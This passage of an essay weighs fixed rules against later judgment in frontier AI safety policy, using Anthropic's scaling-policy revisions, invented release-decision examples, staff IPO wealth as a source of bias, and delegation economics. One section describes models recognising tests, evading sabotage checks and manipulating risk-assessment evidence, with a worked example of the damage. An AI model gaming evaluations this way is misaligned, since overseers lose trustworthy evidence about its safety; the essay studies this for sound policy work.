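| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for the oversight trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | Threshold for new weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | | AI research threshold revised; changes to risk reports |

The average version lasted 128 days, or about four months, which is less than half of the nine months in the example. But if only the two big revisions (2.0 and 3.0) count, the policy lasted 13 months and then 16, both well over nine months.

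Anthropic's labels don't settle which count is better, since a small edit can matter a lot. Version 3.0's wording about doubling the rate of progress could have meant either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Those are very different thresholds, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. Version 2.2 only amended a footnote, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement the same month Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3. Version 3.2 is the only one of the eight revisions that clearly left every threshold and safeguard unchanged.

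It makes more sense to track each threshold separately, because a developer that rewrites one keeps its work on the others. The threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons has been fairly stable. Anthropic described it in nearly the same terms in September 2025 as in its July 2026 policy, though it has since dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Those ten months included ten system cards, so a rule would have been worth writing under the example's assumptions.

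The AI research threshold has been less stable. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and changed it again in February, April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, set the threshold at progress twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. If AI doubled the speed of research while other factors slowed it down, that would arguably cross the April threshold but would not cross the July one. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The April wording was in force for about three months and applied to five system cards, one fewer than the six uses in the example.

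The length of time a rule was in force can also make it look better than it was. Version 1.0 lasted 13 months, but in October 2024 Anthropic pointed to overviews of only two past capability assessments, for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the time Version 1.0 was revised, Anthropic's testers had already replaced the autonomy tasks it named with others they thought better. Version 2.0 dropped the idea of specifying the tests in advance, partly because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each set beforehand. Version 2.2 did much better, since Anthropic published seven system cards in the nine and a half months before the rewrite.

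Anthropic's changelog suggests that rules about particular tests don't last long in this field, while at least one threshold for a particular danger has lasted long enough to be worth writing. This evidence is limited because it comes from one developer, which may revise its policy more readily than others do.

### What raises the count

A rule justifies the work of writing it sooner if several companies share it. Three developers that each make eight comparable decisions a year would reach the required six uses in three months, while one developer would need nine. A shared rule is harder to write, though, because it has to fit models and tests that differ between companies. If it took three times as much work, the three developers would also need nine months. Sharing therefore helps only if the work grows more slowly than the number of companies, which seems likely for a question such as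 whether a model helps amateurs make known weapons.

Anthropic favours something like this. It thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. But it would let a developer cover a broad category of models with one analysis, and it expects to group similar models in its own risk reports. Grouping reduces the number of decisions, so a rule would save less.

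Counting releases also misses people who consult a rule while planning. Engineers who build misuse filters need to know months ahead which model abilities will require them. Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released a model under them. If nobody had decided what would trigger those safeguards, the engineers would have had to guess what the company would later want. Suppose that in the earlier example four teams each save two staff-weeks per release because they can plan around the rule. The rule then saves 18 staff-weeks per use instead of 10, and makes up for the staff time spent on it in five months instead of nine.

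That benefit depends on the teams believing the rule will still apply when they finish. A threshold that changes every few months is of little use for planning a seven-month project.

### Learning from few cases

Rarity also makes it hard to tell whether a rule or a judgment was good. A road authority that sets a speed limit too high will see the effect in the accident figures. Anthropic made only 18 releases between the start of 2025 and early October 2026, and none of them caused a catastrophe. If we generously assume that the releases were independent and equally risky, a 1% chance of catastrophe per release would still have given an 83% chance of seeing none. Even a 15% chance per release can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean record of this length is therefore almost no evidence about whether the thresholds are in the right place.

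Executives learn little about their own judgment from approving 18 releases without disaster, because careless executives would probably have the same record as careful ones. They may come to trust their instincts anyway. They learn even less from decisions to hold a model back, because nobody sees what would have happened if the company had released it. So if someone favors judgment because experienced people will do better than a crude rule, it is fair to ask where those people got the experience.

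Developers can learn faster from smaller events. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity testing, and it kept the new estimate for later models. Attempts to get round safeguards provide many more data points than releases do. Anthropic's policy also requires its risk reports to discuss whether certain past decisions to use a model internally still seem reasonable given what has emerged since.

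Fixed criteria have an advantage that the cost formulas leave out. A developer that gives successive models the same test can see how the results change and compare them with what happens after release. Picking new evidence for each model may help the developer judge each one better, but it leaves less to compare. This is a reason to keep running some old tests even after the developer has stopped basing decisions on them.

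## What new evidence is worth at the moment of decision

A developer knows more about a model after testing it than it did when it wrote its policy. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) shows how later information can favour standards, using the example of a safety device that gets cheaper. If the device is too expensive to be worth installing one year but not the next, a rule that lets manufacturers leave it out becomes wrong, and changing the rule costs money. A standard that requires every cost-justified precaution is right in both years.

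How much developers gain by waiting for new evidence depends on how good the evidence is and on whether a rule could have used it just as well. AI models change faster than most products, but that alone doesn't show that developers should wait.

### A release decision with one test

In this invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous, and holding it back yields 0. A developer that releases every such model averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per model, so it would do better to release none.

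Now suppose the developer has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The test clears 72 of the safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones. Releasing only the cleared models gains 72 and loses 40, a net gain of 0.32 per model.

The test is valuable because it can change the decision. With these stakes, release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Before the test, the chance is 10%, so the developer should hold the model back. Two of the 74 models that the test clears are dangerous (2.7%), so the developer should release a cleared model. Eight of the 26 that it flags are dangerous (31%), so the developer should still hold back a flagged model.

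Other tests would give different results:

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models cleared | Average result of following the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Very cautious | 95% | 50% | 0.35 |
| The one in the example | 80% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Flags every model | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Misses most dangerous models | 40% | 80% | −0.48 |

The very cautious test does slightly better than the one in the example, even though it wrongly flags half of the safe models. A developer that follows the test in the last row does worse than one that never releases anything.

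### A rule can use the same evidence

The developer doesn't have to exercise judgment after seeing the result to get the 0.32. It could get the same 0.32 by writing a contingent rule a year earlier, "release the model if the test clears it, and otherwise don't", and following it mechanically.

A contingent rule is still a rule, however many conditions it has, like Diver's tables for pilots. Waiting for the test therefore has an advantage only over rules that ignore the test, such as a permanent ban.

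Judgment adds value when the decisive evidence is of a kind nobody foresaw. Suppose engineers who use the cleared models internally notice one of the two dangerous ones doing something alarming that nobody had thought to test for. If they can stop its release, the developer avoids a loss of 20, and the average result rises from 0.32 to 0.52. Judgment is therefore worth 0.20 in this example. If someone had thought of that behaviour a year earlier, the rule could have covered it and judgment would have added nothing.

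Judgment can also help when people foresee the evidence but can't specify it. An experienced tester may recognise a worrying transcript without being able to define one in advance. Ten tests with three possible results each can come out in 59,049 ways, but a rule can cover them all by assigning points to each result and setting a limit on the total.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its scaling policy did not require it to. This isn't a clear case for judgment over rules, because Anthropic had no rule that applied and a developer could write one. OpenAI's policy, for example, has levels for hacking ability.

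### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is the main real-world example of a developer giving up contingent rules. The 2023 policy tied safeguards to capability levels through what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

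Some details of Anthropic's first policy had failed by October 2024. The policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and the level of concern, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence. The policy also required tests every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late and said that the extra time had made the tests better. It later lengthened the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also decided that the autonomous abilities named in the policy would no longer require stricter safeguards, only further testing.

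The 2026 rewrite went much further, replacing the implied commitments to pause with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal method that could get round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal may have been too easy, although Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" when setting it.

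Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

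Only the ambiguity of the levels concerns what tests reveal about a model, while the other reasons concern the rest of the world. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating on safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels. That did not happen, but a contingent rule could have allowed for this possibility, for example by requiring a pause only if competitors were also bound by strict safeguards.

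The new policy contains rules of roughly this kind. If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all those with highly capable models can make such arguments. But Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions hold, so it will have to judge when to apply responses that are fixed in advance. Much of the rewrite was a response to competition and politics, which makes it weaker evidence for the timing argument than it first appears.

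### The foresight argument

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He defends the rewrite by arguing that a commitment makes the wrong decision harder if the people writing it anticipate the future correctly, but makes the right decision harder if they anticipate it badly. So the less sure a company is that it can write a good commitment, the riskier it is to make one.

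Information security is one of Karnofsky's examples. The old policy required protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic put a lot of work into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems at once. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet but worries that working on them drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. A badly aimed commitment can also lead staff to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose.

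Karnofsky thinks that something like the policy was needed to make Anthropic's models as hard to misuse for making weapons as they became, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. That target was ambitious but achievable. The higher levels called for protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing or something close to it.

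The argument applies most directly to a commitment to pause. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause on its own, but has little confidence that anyone could describe them well enough in advance. Those circumstances would depend on the model, the political situation and which evidence other people would find convincing.

But this argument leaves out the chance that a later decision, the alternative to a commitment, will also be wrong. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a commitment has a 30% chance of requiring the wrong action. The company should keep its options open if its later judgment has a 20% chance of being wrong, but if that chance is 40%, it should commit despite its doubts about the commitment. Low confidence in a commitment is therefore a reason to avoid it only if the later judgment would be better.

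Karnofsky's own account gives some reason to doubt that it would be. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, and he blames the old policy for attaching drastic consequences to finding that they had them.

The comparison between rules and judgment also depends on the ability to revise commitments, because a mistaken one does damage only until someone changes it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2025, and it took a year. Revision also has a drawback. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that this rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

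### The grey zone

The ambiguity that troubled Anthropic arises when a developer can no longer make a strong case that a model's risk is low but cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is high. This period may last a long time. Karnofsky calls it a "grey zone", and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models know enough to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't establish that the risk is high either, because a model may answer questions about viruses very well without being much help to an amateur who keeps contaminating the samples.

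Karnofsky says the original idea behind these policies overlooked the gap. The designers imagined a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments and competitors. In practice, Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the risk, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to remain in this position for a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone would probably look alarmist.

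This is a good argument against expecting a threshold to trigger international action, but a weaker one for leaving decisions until the evidence arrives. A grey zone is like the test in the release example that flags every model. The chance of danger is still 10% after the test, so someone who waits for the result before deciding knows no more than the author of the policy did.

The decision then depends on the default. A developer can hold a model back unless there is a strong argument that it is safe, or release it unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. With the stakes in the example, holding back is better if the chance of danger is 10%, and release is better if it is 3%. Someone can choose the default before any test results exist, because the choice depends on the stakes and a general estimate of the risk.

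Anthropic says that when it was uncertain, it took a precautionary approach and put the relevant safeguards in place. That was manageable when the safeguards were filters and better security. It is much harder when the safeguard is a pause, and the disagreement about the grey zone is about this harder case. If developers stay in the grey zone for years and carry on as normal until somebody proves that the risk is high, they may be taking a substantial risk throughout.

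### How good the evidence is

Better experiments could narrow the grey zone, but they take time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial provides more direct evidence than a written test because participants had to do the work by hand.

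But it doesn't rule out a worrying effect. Suppose a trial of this size splits its participants evenly and 10% of those without AI help complete the tasks. If AI raised the figure to 28%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI raised it to 15%, the chance would be only about 15%, even though a 50% increase in the number of amateurs who can do dangerous laboratory work could matter a lot.

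The trial also tested models from the middle of 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes this as a general problem with such studies, because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Decision-makers can therefore learn a lot from a careful trial about a model they are no longer considering.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would roughly quadruple between a trial of mid-2025 models and a paper published the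 following February. Models' abilities in biology may not improve at the same rate, but a developer can't safely assume that a result from the previous summer still holds.

Models also become harder to measure as they improve. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To keep measuring, evaluators need tasks that take skilled people several days, and some way to establish how long people take. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that this is happening with the abilities relevant to AI research. This is a problem for judgment as well as for rules tied to particular tests, because people who wait for evidence may get worse evidence than they would have had a year earlier.

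Some evidence arrives only after the event it concerns. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the speed of progress has doubled, and test scores reflect faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a document Anthropic filed for investors. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that such a delay had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

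So even a developer that waits may end up relying on a forecast. That forecast will usually be better than one made three years earlier because it covers a shorter period, but deciding late differs from deciding early only in degree.

Access to more data didn't settle the matter either. In its August risk report, Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR examined the private version of that report and, according to Zinner, calculated that the figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at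 METR but had seen only the public material, read that material as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

One reason for the disagreement, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which interpretation is best.

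The dispute illustrates one advantage of judgment. METR was unsure whether the July models had crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A factor of 1.97 warrants much the same precautions as a factor of 2. The evidence was good enough to show roughly how dangerous the models were, which is all someone exercising judgment needs to know, whereas applying a rule requires determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

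### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can keep ruling out sabotage by its models, because they may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that once AI does much of the company's research, AI systems could manipulate some of the evidence in a risk assessment.

In the release example, if 10% of the dangerous models that the test would have flagged instead recognise it and behave well, the value of following the test falls from 0.32 to 0.16. At 20% the value is zero, and at 50%, the case in the last row of the table, it is −0.48. The test would still clear most safe models, so its results would look normal even when following it did harm.

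If testers discover that a model recognised a test, judgment has a clear advantage over a rule that still requires release after a pass, because testers can discount the result and look for other evidence. But once developers know that models may recognise tests, they can account for this in the rule, for instance by counting a pass only if a separate check finds no sign of recognition. If testers don't discover the problem, the pass will mislead them whether they use judgment or follow the rule.

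### Whether experts use extra evidence well

Even good evidence helps only if people combine it sensibly. Psychologists have tested this by comparing experts' predictions with those made by a formula or other fixed procedure. Grove, Zald and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons from research on human health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which suggests that rich, vivid information can make judgment less accurate relative to a formula.

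The best-known exception comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the comparison famous. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, even though one is enough to keep the professor at home.

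A model that does something alarming and unforeseen during internal use is a broken leg, and in the earlier example noticing one was worth 0.20 per model, or 20 per 100 models. But people who can overrule a test may also mistake ordinary cases for broken legs. Suppose the same engineers persuade the company to release some of the flagged models, and pick them no better than chance. Releasing all 26 flagged models out of every 100 would gain 18 and lose 160, a net loss of 142, so releasing one in seven of them loses about 20. That cancels the benefit of catching the dangerous model. Judgment beats the contingent rule here only if people overrule the test less often than that, or have good reasons when they do.

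These studies transfer poorly to catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers usually build such formulas from many past cases with known outcomes, such as patients who did or didn't recover. No developer has a record of AI catastrophes to build one from. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare events. If one release in 100 led to catastrophe, a formula that always predicted safety would be right 99% of the time but would miss every catastrophe.

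Another problem with using the studies to defend rules in frontier AI is that they favour formulas checked against results, whereas a capability threshold is mostly an earlier judgment by experts. Following the threshold means trusting what those experts thought before the model existed over what people think after testing it. The later group has seen more evidence, but it also knows which model the company wants to release and how much a delay would cost.

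## When the decision maker stands to gain

Deciding late works best if the person deciding wants the right answer, as the courts in Kaplow's analysis do. A developer judging its own model has a lot to gain from one answer, and the prospect of that gain can change its decision even if it reads the evidence correctly.

In the earlier release example, 10% of new models were dangerous, releasing a safe one gained 1, and releasing a dangerous one lost 20. Suppose the developer gets the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the loss, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. The developer then loses 4 from a dangerous release, so it will want to release any model whose chance of being dangerous is below 20%. The limit that is best for everyone affected, taken together, is 4.8%. This gap can exist even if nobody lies. *Bias* here means any such gap between the choice a decision maker prefers and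 the choice that is best for everyone affected, given the same evidence.

A good test can make the bias harmless. In the example, models that the test cleared had a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and models that it flagged had a 31% chance. The developer's limit of 20% lies between the two, so the developer correctly releases the cleared models and holds back the flagged ones. If the test flags every model, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous stays at 10%. The developer then releases everything, for an average result of −1.1, when it should have released nothing. A moderately biased judge therefore does the most damage when the evidence is inconclusive.

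A stronger bias makes even a good test useless. If the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, its limit rises to 33% and it releases the flagged models too. A contingent rule would still yield 0.32 per model if somebody could make the developer follow it.

### What a frontier developer gains

The clearest recent figures concern Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its staff own a large part of the company. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total value of employees' holdings at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees.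 That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees have far more than recent ones.

These holdings give staff a direct interest in the share price. If holding back a model lowered the price by 5% from the $83 the shares first sold for, employees would together lose about $12 billion on paper, or $2.3 million each on average. Nobody knows whether a delay would have that effect, and investors might reward a company for avoiding a disaster. But the people who assess a model and the executives who decide on it almost certainly know how much money they have at stake.

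Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). This reduces their personal gain, but it may not reduce the bias by as much, because someone who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to prefer a higher share price.

Revenue and competition add to the pressure to put new models to use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. An unreleased model brings in no sales to help cover them. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. That gives the company a reason to use new models internally even when it isn't ready to sell them.

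In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. A catastrophe on that scale would also harm the company's staff and their families, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. An employee's share of the loss is a few lives out of billions, whereas the average employee's share of the gain is tens of millions of dollars.

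The usual analysis assumes an unbiased judge, and these figures show that this is a poor description of a frontier developer. They don't show that money has changed a finding at Anthropic. The company stopped general release of new advanced models soon after the share sale, so commercial interest doesn't settle every decision.

### Plans that stop looking best

Deciding late can go wrong even if the decision maker is unbiased, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan today but will no longer look best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens in between.

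One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, however, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. If the government announces that it will never build dams, people who understand this will build houses anyway. The government then builds the dams, which is the expensive outcome it wanted to avoid, even though everyone chose sensibly at each step. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

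Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + natural rate

Here λ is a positive constant, and the natural rate is the unemployment rate when people predict inflation correctly. As an invented example, suppose λ is 1, the natural rate is 5%, and everyone wants to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation. If people expect no inflation, a policymaker can improve the outcome by choosing 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 2.5%. But people can work this out, so they won't expect zero. The temptation to surprise them disappears only when they expect 5% inflation and get it. Unemployment is then still 5%, and a policymaker bound to zero inflation would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

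A policymaker who chooses the best action each time treats what people have already done as fixed. But people acted partly on a prediction of that choice, and a policymaker who could commit in advance would take this effect into account. The mistake isn't short-sightedness, and it doesn't require a conflict of interest. The economist Nancy Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasizes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

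A developer can run into the same problem. Suppose it announces that it won't release its next model until certain safeguards work. A year later the model is ready and the safeguards aren't. The company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and the computing bills are due, so releasing the model with weaker safeguards may look like the best option, even to people who care about safety. If staff foresee this, the sales team will promise customers the original release date, and the engineers building the safeguards will find it harder to get help from other teams. The safeguards then end up weaker than if everyone had believed the announcement.

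The contracts and promises have the same effect as houses on the flood plain. This suggests that a developer that wants to remain able to pause should write a rule about pausing and also limit the commitments that assume it won't pause.

Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on other people planning around the later decision. If nobody does, a well-meaning AI developer loses nothing by waiting for the evidence.

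### How much freedom to give a biased expert

Bias in the decision maker strengthens the case for rules over judgment, and evidence that arrives after the rules are written weakens it. A small mathematical model shows how these two effects trade off. In it, someone writes a policy for a developer that will later know more about its AI model than the policy writer does now. The policy writer could be a regulator, the company's board, or the company itself a year earlier.

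Let θ be the widest release of the model that would be safe. At the time of writing nobody knows θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer later learns θ exactly, but it prefers a release of θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If the actual release is *x*, the loss is (*x* − θ)². (The 0 and 1 only mark the range in which the safe limit could lie. A developer with a free hand can go beyond 1.)

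A developer that chooses freely goes too far by *b* every time, so the loss is *b*². The best fixed rule requires a release of exactly ½ whatever the evidence. That can be too high or too low by up to ½, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The writer can also set a cap *c* and let the developer choose anything up to it. While θ is below *c* − *b*, the cap makes no difference and the loss is *b*². Above that point the developer releases at the cap and the loss is (*c* − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

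*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3

The derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. The loss at that point is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. For biases up to ½, no scheme that only restricts the developer's choices does better.

| Bias *b* | Loss under free choice | Loss under a fixed rule at ½ | Best cap | Loss under the best cap | How often the developer hits the cap |
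|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 | Always |

With a bias of 0.2, free choice beats the fixed rule because the developer's knowledge helps more than its bias hurts. The two are equally good at a bias of about 0.29, and at 0.4 the fixed rule is better. The cap beats both until the bias reaches 0.5, where it becomes a fixed rule.

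The cap works because it restricts the developer only when the developer wants a very wide release. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the cap is 0.8. If the safe limit is 0.3, the developer releases at 0.5, as it would have done without the cap. If the safe limit is 0.7, the developer wants 0.9 but has to stop at 0.8, which is closer to the safe limit. The cap does harm when the model is very safe. If the safe limit is 0.95, the release is too narrow by 0.15. The best cap balances these effects and equals the average safe limit in the cases where the developer hits the cap.

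Setting the cap requires an estimate of the bias, which the writer may get wrong. If the writer underestimates the bias, assuming 0.2 when it is 0.4, the cap loses some of its benefit. The loss is 0.088, slightly worse than under the fixed rule but much better than the 0.160 under free choice. If the writer overestimates the bias, assuming 0.4 when it is 0.2, the cap has no benefit, because the loss is 0.040, the same as under free choice.

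The answer also depends on how much there is to learn. Suppose the writer already knows enough to narrow the safe limit to a range half as wide. A fixed rule in the middle of that range then loses only 0.021, so it does better than free choice at a bias of 0.2. In general, free choice is better than a fixed rule only if the bias is less than about 29% of the width of the range. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when a developer will learn a lot and its interests differ little from other people's.

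The study of this kind of problem goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1980 discussion paper, *On the Theory of Delegation*. In his model, someone with authority can't pay a better-informed agent to be honest, but can limit what the agent may choose. Other economists have since found that the best limit is a cap in quite different settings. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) combined Holmström's problem with Kydland and Prescott's inflation problem. Their central bank has private information about the economy and is tempted to create surprise inflation. They found that society should set a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose any rate up to it. The worse the temptation, the lower the maximum should be, and in a 2003 version of the paper they add that the bank should have no discretion once the problem is severe enough.

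Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how people should restrict their own future spending if they expect to learn more about their needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that the analysis is also relevant when one party's choice affects others, as a developer's does. Halac and Yared extended the analysis to governments that are biased towards spending and whose circumstances persist from one period to the next. That is closer to frontier AI, where a developer can learn something about the next model from the current one.

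*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrected two of the 2006 results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a deliberate waste of resources, so a simple cap isn't always best. For example, a scheme might allow a higher choice only to people who accept a pointless cost, which they will do only if they really need that choice.

The model also leaves out a good deal about AI. It measures a release on a single scale, although a developer chooses who gets access, what the AI system may do, and how closely to monitor it. It treats a release that is too narrow as equally bad as one that is too wide by the same amount, which does not fit catastrophic risks. It also assumes that someone can enforce the cap.

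### Shaping a standard before anyone applies it

So far the developer has judged its own case. Letting a regulator judge instead removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a large company can still influence the regulator's decisions. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) analyse this in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*.

A regulator wants banks to take a precaution if it is cheap enough, but only the banks know what it costs. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement in advance, based on a guess about the cost. Under a standard, the banks act first, and the regulator looks at what they did before setting the requirement. Banks that did too little must then catch up at extra cost. If there are many small banks, the regulator can learn the true cost of the precaution from their behaviour, and no single bank can affect the requirement.

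A single large bank can avoid a precaution by delaying until it is no longer worth requiring. Suppose a precaution is worth 0.75 to other people and costs the bank either 0.10 or 1, with equal probability. (These three figures come from an illustration by Kotowski and colleagues; the rest of the example is invented.) A rule that requires the precaution yields an average net benefit of 0.20. Suppose instead that the regulator uses a standard, and that adding the precaution late costs an extra 0.70. Even if the bank's cost is low, a late change would cost 0.80 to gain 0.75, so a regulator who wants the best outcome would not require it. The bank knows this from the start and does nothing. Kotowski and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis", and it is the same problem as in the flood plain example.

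Frontier AI has some of the features that cause the problem. It has only a few developers, all of them large. Changing how a company secures or trains a model is much harder once the model exists and customers depend on it. If a regulator waits to see each model before deciding what to require, the sensible requirements may by then be too expensive to impose.

Companies can also shape a standard by delaying safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. Developers therefore have an incentive not to adopt an expensive safeguard early, because doing so could lead regulators to require it.

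But large firms don't always make standards worse. If late adjustment costs 0.20 instead of 0.70 in the example, the regulator can credibly threaten to order the precaution, so the bank takes it from the start and drops it later only if the precaution's costs turn out to be high. The standard then yields 0.225, slightly more than the rule. So the case for a rule is strongest where late changes are expensive.

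Rules are immune to this strategy only once they exist. A regulator writing a rule usually depends on the companies for information. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, warn that regulated parties may use this dependence to get rules that serve their own interests, particularly when the regulator tailors a rule to one activity. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator will enforce a rule it has announced, even against a bank with high costs, but a company that writes its own rules has no regulator to enforce them.

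### Pressure on the finding

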